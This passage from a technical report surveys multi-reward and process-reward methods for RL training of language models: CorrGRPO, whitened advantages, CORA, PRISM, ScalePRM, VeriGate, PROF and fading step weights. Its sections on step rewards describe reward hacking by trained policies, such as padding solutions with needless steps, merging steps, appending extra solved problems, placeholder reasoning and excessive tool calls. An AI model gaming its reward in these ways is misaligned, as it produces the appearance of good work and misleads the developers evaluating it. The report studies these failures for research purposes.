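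| 12, 12, 15, 9 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.42, +0.42, +0.73, −1.58 |

When the majority answer is correct, adding the agreement reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged and doubles GDPO's. When the majority answer is wrong, GRPO gives it (12) the same positive advantage as the correct answer (15). GDPO gives 15 a slightly larger advantage than 12, but the advantage for 12 is still positive.

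Giving the agreement reward only for correct answers would prevent this, but it would make the two rewards even more correlated. It would also require the true answer, which the agreement reward was supposed to replace.

### Scaling by correlation

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the fact that the variance of a total is the sum of all the covariances between its parts. A reward with a large scale can dominate that sum and so determine how large every advantage in the group is. They keep GRPO's numerator but replace the covariances with correlations:

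A_i = Σ_k (r_ik − mean(r_k)) / √(Σ_k Σ_m ρ_km)

Here ρ_km is the correlation between rewards k and m within the group, and each r_ik already includes its weight. A reward that doesn't vary adds nothing to the denominator.

If two rewards are exact copies, the numerator and the denominator both double, so the second copy has no effect. Adding an agreement reward therefore leaves CorrGRPO's advantages unchanged when the majority answer is right. The formula also keeps small bonuses from producing large advantages. In the group of four correct rollouts with slightly different consistency scores, the advantages are ±0.005 instead of ±1.

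However, CorrGRPO multiplies all of GRPO's advantages in a group by the same positive number, so it can't change an advantage's sign or how the rollouts rank. The correct rollout in the first example still gets a negative advantage, −0.14 instead of −0.30. The rollouts in the group of two get ±0.5 whether the second one earns one reward or both. When the majority answer is 12, CorrGRPO still encourages 12 as much as 15.

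Hu and colleagues trained coding models with seven rewards. The largest was for passing every test, and another measured how similar the program's structure was to a reference solution's. The table shows average accuracy on four coding benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
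| 1.5 billion | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

CorrGRPO scored highest at every size. On tool calling, where the rewards compared each call with a reference call, it beat GRPO by 1.1 to 3.9 points on a benchmark not used in training.

Correlation may not explain all of these gains, because CorrGRPO also changes the size of the updates. The largest weight in the coding reward is 0.6, and a score of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so no weighted reward has a standard deviation above 0.3. Unless the rewards are negatively correlated, this makes CorrGRPO's advantages less than a third as large as GRPO's. The advantages shrink most in groups whose responses differ only on minor rewards, which might help even if the correlations were unimportant.

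### Removing the shared part

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, try to remove the double counting itself. Their method standardises each reward over the batch and then "whitens" the results, which converts them into uncorrelated components that each stay as close as possible to one original reward. If w is the list of weights, Â a rollout's standardised scores and Σ the matrix of correlations between rewards, the advantage before a final rescaling is:

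A = wᵀ · Σ^(−1/2) · Â

Suppose correctness has a weight of 1, agreement has a weight of 0.3, and their correlation is 0.8.

| | Correctness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen weight | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Weight on the uncorrelated component in a plain sum | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| Weight on the original reward after whitening | 1.27 | −0.30 |

In a plain sum, the uncorrelated part of agreement has more than twice its intended weight. Whitening corrects this, but the weight on the original agreement score becomes negative. Of two equally correct rollouts, the one with less agreement would then get the higher advantage. For two rewards with weights a > b, Olaleye and colleagues show that the smaller weight turns negative when the correlation exceeds:

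2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. If the weights are equal, whitening only rescales the sum, and the final step undoes the rescaling, so whitening does not reduce the double counting in the equal-weight example.

The researchers saw this reversal when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. The policy earned the format reward only if its answer was also correct, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. Accuracy kept rising, but the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 as the policy learned to give correct answers in the wrong format.

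On tool calling, whitening gave a weighted training reward 3.8% higher than GDPO's with three rewards and 3.9% higher with four. It did not improve accuracy on held-out problems. With three rewards, the average accuracy score was 0.438, compared with 0.446 for GDPO, but the difference was not significant. With four, it was about 0.49, compared with 0.52 for both GDPO and plain GRPO. With two rewards, whitening did worse than GDPO even in training. The researchers do not recommend whitening for improving held-out accuracy.

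They also question whether double counting is always a mistake. If a weight of 0.3 is the value of one extra unit of the raw reward, the correlation needs no correction. A correction is needed only if 0.3 is supposed to be the value of what agreement adds beyond correctness.

### A separate advantage for consistency

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a different kind of consistency, namely whether a response's reasoning supports its final answer. They found mismatches throughout GRPO training of vision-language models. In these cases, the final answer was correct more often than the reasoning, which fits a reward that checks only the answer.

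A small classifier reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and estimates the probability that they are consistent. CORA then gives this score its own advantage:

A_i = α · (task_i − mean(task)) / std(task) + β · (cons_i − mean(cons)) / std(cons)

The task reward is the correctness reward plus the format reward. Cao and colleagues tested the separation by also training a version that first added the consistency score to the task reward. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the share of inconsistent responses in brackets.

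| Benchmark | No consistency reward | Added to the total | Separate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (visual perception) | 77.8% (8.1%) | 76.1% (1.2%) | 78.2% (7.4%) |
| MathVision | 13.0% (15.8%) | 14.1% (10.6%) | 17.0% (8.3%) |
| MathVista | 67.9% (9.9%) | 68.1% (0.5%) | 69.3% (6.5%) |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1% (16.3%) | 75.3% (0.6%) | 76.6% (3.4%) |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3% (12.5%) | 30.8% (3.3%) | 31.8% (2.5%) |

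Adding consistency to the total reward nearly eliminated mismatches on three benchmarks, but it lowered accuracy on three of the five. The researchers think accuracy fell because most rollouts in a group are equally correct late in training, so differences in consistency dominate the total. The example with four correct rollouts shows the same effect.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separation, though, because CORA also multiplied the consistency advantage by a β of 0.05 or 0.5, depending on the training set, and the summed version replaced the formula that contains β. A summed version with a smaller consistency weight might have kept more accuracy. On two training sets, CORA was meant to reduce the consistency weight gradually. By the published formula, this reduction has almost no effect until the reward is switched off, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels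 the weight.

Responses can also be consistent but wrong. On PuzzleVQA, the share of responses that were correct and consistent rose from 62.6% to 73.6%, while the share that were wrong and consistent rose from 21.0% to 22.7%. On CVBench, replacing the classifier with GPT-4o-mini, a stricter judge, lowered inconsistency from 7.4% to 6.0% but also lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 75.3%. Results were mixed for smaller models. With Qwen2-VL-2B, accuracy on MathVision was 15.4% without the consistency reward and 11.7% with it.

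### One policy for each reward

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, avoid combining the rewards into one advantage. Their method, PRISM, trains a positive policy for each reward and one negative policy, which learns to produce responses that fail on any of the rewards. All the policies are the same language model with different learned prefixes. At each token, PRISM combines their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

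logit = Σ_k α_k · logit_k − γ · logit_negative

The weights α_k add up to 1 + γ. One setting with three rewards used 0.55, 0.25 and 0.25 for the positive policies and 0.05 for the negative one. A developer can change these weights after training. Giving the largest weight to correctness, format or length led to the best result on that measure.

Every positive policy updates the same underlying model, so the policies are not fully independent. The negative policy trains only its prefix. Generation also needs more memory and computation as the number of policies grows, and three rewards require four policies.

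The table shows results after training on science questions with rewards for correctness and format. Each cell gives accuracy on GPQA, then the share of responses that were both correct and properly formatted.

| Model | GRPO, summed rewards | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.5%, 6.3% | 28.4%, 8.7% | 33.0%, 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.9%, 21.2% | 29.0%, 21.4% | 29.2%, 25.7% |
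| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 29.9%, 27.5% | 29.9%, 26.8% | 31.9%, 28.6% |

PRISM's largest gain was in format. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B followed the format in 81% of responses when trained with PRISM, compared with 26% with GDPO. The gains in accuracy were much smaller. Liang and colleagues report an 8.0-point lead in overall score for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but one of the averages behind it doesn't match the method used for the other rows. When that average is calculated like the others, the lead is 2.6 points.

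### Which rewards the experiments used

Most of these experiments used a reference only for the main correctness reward. Two added the kinds of score most relevant to this report, which measure similarity to a reference solution and consistency between reasoning and answer.

| Method | Main reward | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GDEPO | Lean's verdict | Length, repetition |
| GDPO | Match with a reference answer or tool call, or code tests | Format, length, absence of bugs |
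| CorrGRPO | Code tests, match with a reference tool call, or completing an agent's task | Similarity to reference code, format, successful execution, speed, resistance to attacks |
| Whitened Advantage Summation | Match with a reference answer or tool call | Format, length, structure |
| CORA | Match with a reference answer | Format, consistency of reasoning and answer |
| PRISM | Correctness, or helpfulness | Format, length, safety |

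None of the experiments combined a majority-vote reward with other rewards. That case is harder because agreement and correctness stop rising together when the policy collapses. CorrGRPO recomputes its correlations for every group, so it would adjust immediately, but only by changing the size of the update. Whitening uses a running average in which a batch's weight halves every 69 steps, so it could keep applying the old correlation well after the collapse begins.

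## Combining step scores with final-answer rewards

CORA's consistency reward gives one score to a whole chain. A PRM can instead score each step, and a developer can add those scores to the final-answer reward. The combined reward is unusually easy to exploit because the policy controls how many steps it writes and where each one ends.

### What answer-only training leaves out

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether training on final answers makes a model rely on its reasoning. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts a chain off after each token and makes the policy answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability of the policy's original answer after k tokens, and p_T the probability after the full chain:

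CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes/no distributions with those probabilities. If the policy is equally sure of its answer before and after reasoning, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the chain and 0.9 for the rest, CIR is about 0.27 (with base-2 logarithms).

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), deletes the answer from the chain and gives the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is right, so a clear chain that leads to a wrong answer can score well on both.

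Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises with automatic graders. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. In an extreme case, a Llama model's entire reasoning chain for a number puzzle became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

They also trained models to answer without reasoning. Compared with these, the models that reasoned were about 5 points less accurate on average on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks.

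On the most difficult MATH problems, by contrast, answer-only training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The declines may therefore occur mostly on tasks that a model can learn to solve without writing out its reasoning.

A chain can also influence the answer and still contain mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used Claude to check responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning and found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of those with correct answers. After answer-only GRPO, the share on test problems was 8%. The two checks may not have used the same problems, but the drop suggests that answer-only training removes many flawed chains.

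Step scores could also help when every rollout for a problem fails, which leaves GRPO with no reward differences to learn from. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned no reward on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and 39.9% after one pass through the data. On the harder DAPO problems, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%.

To address this, Yu and colleagues added CIR or SR to the answer reward. Adding either one generally raised both measures, and final accuracy was similar. A policy could raise SR by copying the question into its chain, so they also used a stricter version of SR that deletes paraphrases of the question, and that score also improved. These rewards score the chain as a whole, so they don't depend directly on how the policy divides it into steps.

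### Four combinations in ScalePRM

PRM-CoT, the reward model that learned from majority votes on each step, judges every step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Rahman and colleagues used it to test four rewards on the same policy. None of the four used true answers. Let y be the verdict (1 or 0), n the number of steps and k the number that the PRM judges correct:

- **Verdict only:** r = y
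- **Step average:** r = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y
- **Global:** A = 0.8 · A_verdict + 0.2 · A_step
- **Selective:** A = A_verdict on steps whose judgement agrees with its sign, and 0 on the others

The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Training on true answers gave 38%.

| Reward | Accuracy | Exploit without further rules |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 41.13% | Appending other problems that the policy could solve |
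| Step average | Lowest of the four | Splitting the work into needless steps |
| Global | 41.19% | Merging the whole solution into one step |
| Selective | 44.0% | Adding more and more steps |

Format rules stopped the first exploit, which does not depend on step scores. A reward model that gave only a verdict, with no step judgements, worked until about training step 400 and then failed suddenly.

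Averaging the step scores rewards padding. Suppose a wrong solution has three steps and the PRM rejects one of them. The step term is 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.27. If the policy splits the two good steps into 19 and keeps the same mistake, the term rises to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. In one published example, the policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, with the same answer. The longer version used separate steps to state that each of two numbers was in base b.

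The global reward has the opposite effect. In a rollout of n steps, each correct step earns 1/n and each wrong step −1/n. As in the process version of GRPO, each token then gets the sum of the standardised values for its own step and every later one. Suppose two rollouts are entirely correct, but one has a single step and the other has four. The step rewards are 1 for the first rollout and 0.25 for each step of the second, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The single step therefore gets +2, while each of the four steps gets −0.5, so the tokens in the first of those four get −2. Training favours the single-step solution even though the other is just as good.

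The selective reward is meant to avoid penalizing good steps in failed solutions or rewarding bad steps in successful ones. But PRM-CoT found few of the mistakes as solutions grew longer. The formula gives no penalty to a failed solution whose steps all pass.

Rahman and colleagues added penalties related to the number of steps to prevent the last two exploits, and the scores for the global and selective rewards appear to include these penalties. They do not give a formula for them, so it is hard to tell how much of the selective reward's success depends on the penalties.

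The selective reward's lead is also uncertain. The table lists the verdict-only policy at 41.13%, but elsewhere the paper reports that it averages 45.1% on the same three benchmarks with greedy decoding and 44.3% over 16 samples per problem. Both figures are more than three points higher than the table's, a larger difference than the selective reward's lead.

### Blending with true answers

Adding step scores to a final-answer reward can hurt training even when the reward uses true answers. Ye and colleagues added a PRM's average step score, with a weight of 0.8, to a reward for matching the true answer. The policy wrote increasingly long and repetitive responses, and its entropy quickly fell towards zero. Final accuracy was lower than with answer-only GRPO for all three models they trained.

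Blending worked better when the step scores were reliable. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated arithmetic word problems from graphs that specify every quantity and how it depends on the others. A program compares the policy's solution with the graph. The reward is:

R = α · R_answer + (1 − α) · R_steps

R_steps is the share of quantities in the reference graph that the solution derives correctly. Since the problem fixes the number of quantities, the policy can't raise this share by padding its solution. The best mix gave the final answer a weight of 0.2. Rewarding a correct answer only if every step was also correct worked even better.

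Including step checks raised accuracy by 4–5% on problems with more operations than those used in training. However, the test counted a solution as correct only if its steps also matched the graph, so some of the gain may come from better steps in solutions whose final answers were already right. The result mainly shows what accurate step checks can do, since the models had only 100 million parameters and were trained entirely on synthetic problems.

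### Using step scores only when every rollout fails

VeriGate restricts the PRM to problems on which the answer reward gives no information. If some rollouts are right and others wrong, training is ordinary GRPO. If all are right, there is no reward-driven update. If all are wrong, the PRM scores each step, and step j gets the sum of its own score and all later ones:

c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_n

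The step's advantage is the difference between c_j and the mean of these sums over all steps in the group, divided by the sums' standard deviation. P2S, which compares rollouts with a chain the policy wrote itself, also waits until every rollout has failed.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every c in a group, or multiplying every c by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. This blocks exploits that raise all the sums equally, but not ones that add steps to a particular rollout. Suppose two rollouts are wrong and the PRM gives every step 0.8, but one has two steps and the other has four. The first step of the shorter rollout gets −0.16, while the first step of the longer one gets +1.72. The gate limits this problem because the PRM loses its influence when at least one rollout is right.

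The table averages accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True answers only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores as the reward | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate (PRM only) | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate contributed more than the formula for step-level advantages. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6% and answer-only GRPO 42.0%. The average gains for the two models were 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Agrawal and colleagues report them as about 20% and 12% because they average relative changes, so a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on AMC counts as 84%.

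They also tried adding the answer reward to every step score on every problem, with no gate. Giving this reward more weight did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

The gate's drawback is that it relies on the PRM for the hardest problems. The PRM's scores separated right from wrong solutions fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on the DAPO problems. On problems that the policy usually failed, a second PRM gave higher scores to VeriGate's reasoning than to that of a policy trained directly on the first PRM's scores (0.142 versus 0.033). VeriGate's steps may have been better, but it did not solve more of these problems, as the two policies earned almost the same reward for correct answers (0.016 versus 0.017).

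### Using step scores to choose training examples

PROF, a method by Ye and colleagues, uses step scores only to select which rollouts to train on. It samples more rollouts than it needs, separates those with right answers from those with wrong ones, and keeps the two groups as equal in size as possible. Among the rollouts with right answers, it keeps those with the highest average step scores, after penalizing solutions that have just one step or too many. GRPO then trains on the selected rollouts with the answer reward alone.

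There are two versions. PROF-POS picks the wrong rollouts at random, while PROF-BOTH is meant to keep those with the weakest steps. (The published formula would do the reverse, because it multiplies the step average by −1 for wrong answers and then keeps the lowest values.)

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. "Blend" is the reward that adds the average step score.

| Model | True answers only | Blend | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
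|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

PROF-POS beat answer-only training on every model, but PROF-BOTH did slightly worse than answer-only training on Llama. The PRM came from the Qwen family, so it may have scored Llama's mistakes less reliably. The 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PROF-POS still reached 51.0% when the PRM was a weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters.

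Sampling extra rollouts takes more computation, but PROF kept an advantage of almost two points when Ye and colleagues compared runs with equal estimated compute. Randomly selecting rollouts to balance right and wrong ones was only slightly better than plain GRPO, so most of the gain came from the step scores.

The filter is not very accurate. It removed the lower-scoring half of the correct responses, which included 65.9% of all correct responses with flawed reasoning. Removing half at random would have caught about 50%. By these figures, the share of correct responses with flawed reasoning would fall from 26.3% to about 18%. After full training, 6% of PROF's correct test responses had flawed reasoning, compared with 8% for GRPO.

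A PRM's mistakes do less damage here than in a blended reward, because a wrong answer can never get a positive reward, however highly the PRM scores its steps. The mistakes still affect which correct solutions the policy learns from, so PROF could gradually favour a style that the PRM scores highly. PROF also can't help when every rollout is wrong, since the rollouts it keeps all have the same reward.

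### Fading out the step scores

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, reduced the weight of the process reward to zero during training. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools, so the "steps" were turns in which the model called a tool or inspected footage. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each turn three times, and the advantage was:

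A = A_outcome + λ · A_process

Two runs trained on the same 716 tasks. One kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. The other kept it at 0.5 for 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten, and then used only the outcome reward. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for three of the four task types, the average over all test tasks, and the share of attempts that ran out of budget.

| Training | Choosing shots | Rough cut | Fine cut | All tasks | Ran out of budget |
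|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Fading weight | 0.804 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model averaged 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 after outcome-only training, and often gathered evidence until it had no budget left to finish. This resembles step inflation in ScalePRM, since both policies took more of the steps that the judge scored highly without doing the task better.

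Fading the weight helped most on the fine cut, the longest task. The judge rated 17% of turns in the untrained model's attempts at this task as helpful and 36% as harmful, a more even mix than on the other tasks. A single outcome reward can't distinguish helpful turns from harmful ones, so turn-level scores could add more information here.

However, the fine-cut score comes entirely from another Gemini model's judgement of the finished video. On shot selection, which a program scores by comparing the chosen shots with the real trailer, the fading weight did slightly worse than outcome-only training. After seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, the researchers also chose when to fade the weight, so a developer with a new task would need a reliable outcome measure to find the right time.

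### Comparing the remedies

Each paper compares its remedy with alternatives, keeping the model and training tasks the same. The table collects these comparisons, with all scores out of 100.

| Remedy | Outcome reward only | Step scores without the remedy | Step scores with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gating (VeriGate, 1.5 billion parameters) | 24.8 | 21.7 | 27.8 |
| Filtering (PROF-BOTH, 7 billion) | 49.9 | 47.3 | 51.7 |
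| Fading (video editing, 9 billion) | 41.3 | 33.4 | 44.7 |

In all three cases, unrestricted step scores did worse than the outcome reward alone, while restricted ones did 1.8 to 3.4 points better. This is fair evidence for limiting a PRM's influence, but not for choosing one limit over another. The models, tasks and PRMs differ between rows, and none of these papers compares gating, filtering and fading directly. The setups in the middle column also differ, because VeriGate without its gate uses no answer reward.

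All of these runs also had an outcome score that did not come from the policy's own votes. If the majority answer were the label, VeriGate would never use the PRM, because it does so only when every rollout in a group fails, and at least one rollout always matches its own group's majority answer. Training would then be plain majority voting. The PRM could contribute only if the label came from another source, or if a rule such as JURY-RL's withheld the label.

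PROF would sort the rollouts incorrectly whenever the majority was wrong. If the answers were 12, 12, 15 and 9, and 15 was correct, it would treat the two 12s as right and prefer the one with the more convincing steps. If PROF-BOTH works as described, it would tend to discard the rollout ending at 15 because its steps look too good for an answer labeled wrong. This would avoid penalizing the correct rollout but would not reinforce it.

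Fading out the step scores looks riskiest when the final-answer label comes from a majority vote, because the vote would then be the only reward late in training, when majority-vote runs have tended to collapse. A PRM that stayed active could still penalize a policy that gives the same answer to every problem.

Zhang and colleagues' strict rule would protect best against wrong majority answers, since such an answer would earn no reward unless every step also passed. But their step check uses a graph that already contains the answer. Without that graph, a PRM would have to check the steps, and the rule would be only as reliable as the PRM.

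Of these experiments, only ScalePRM combines step scores with a final reward that uses neither the true answer nor a reference. The same model produces both the verdicts and the step judgements, so if it misses a mistake in a step, it will often miss it in the verdict too. Combining them therefore provides less independent evidence than combining a PRM's scores with a reward based on the true answer, which may be one reason the global reward did no better than the verdict alone.
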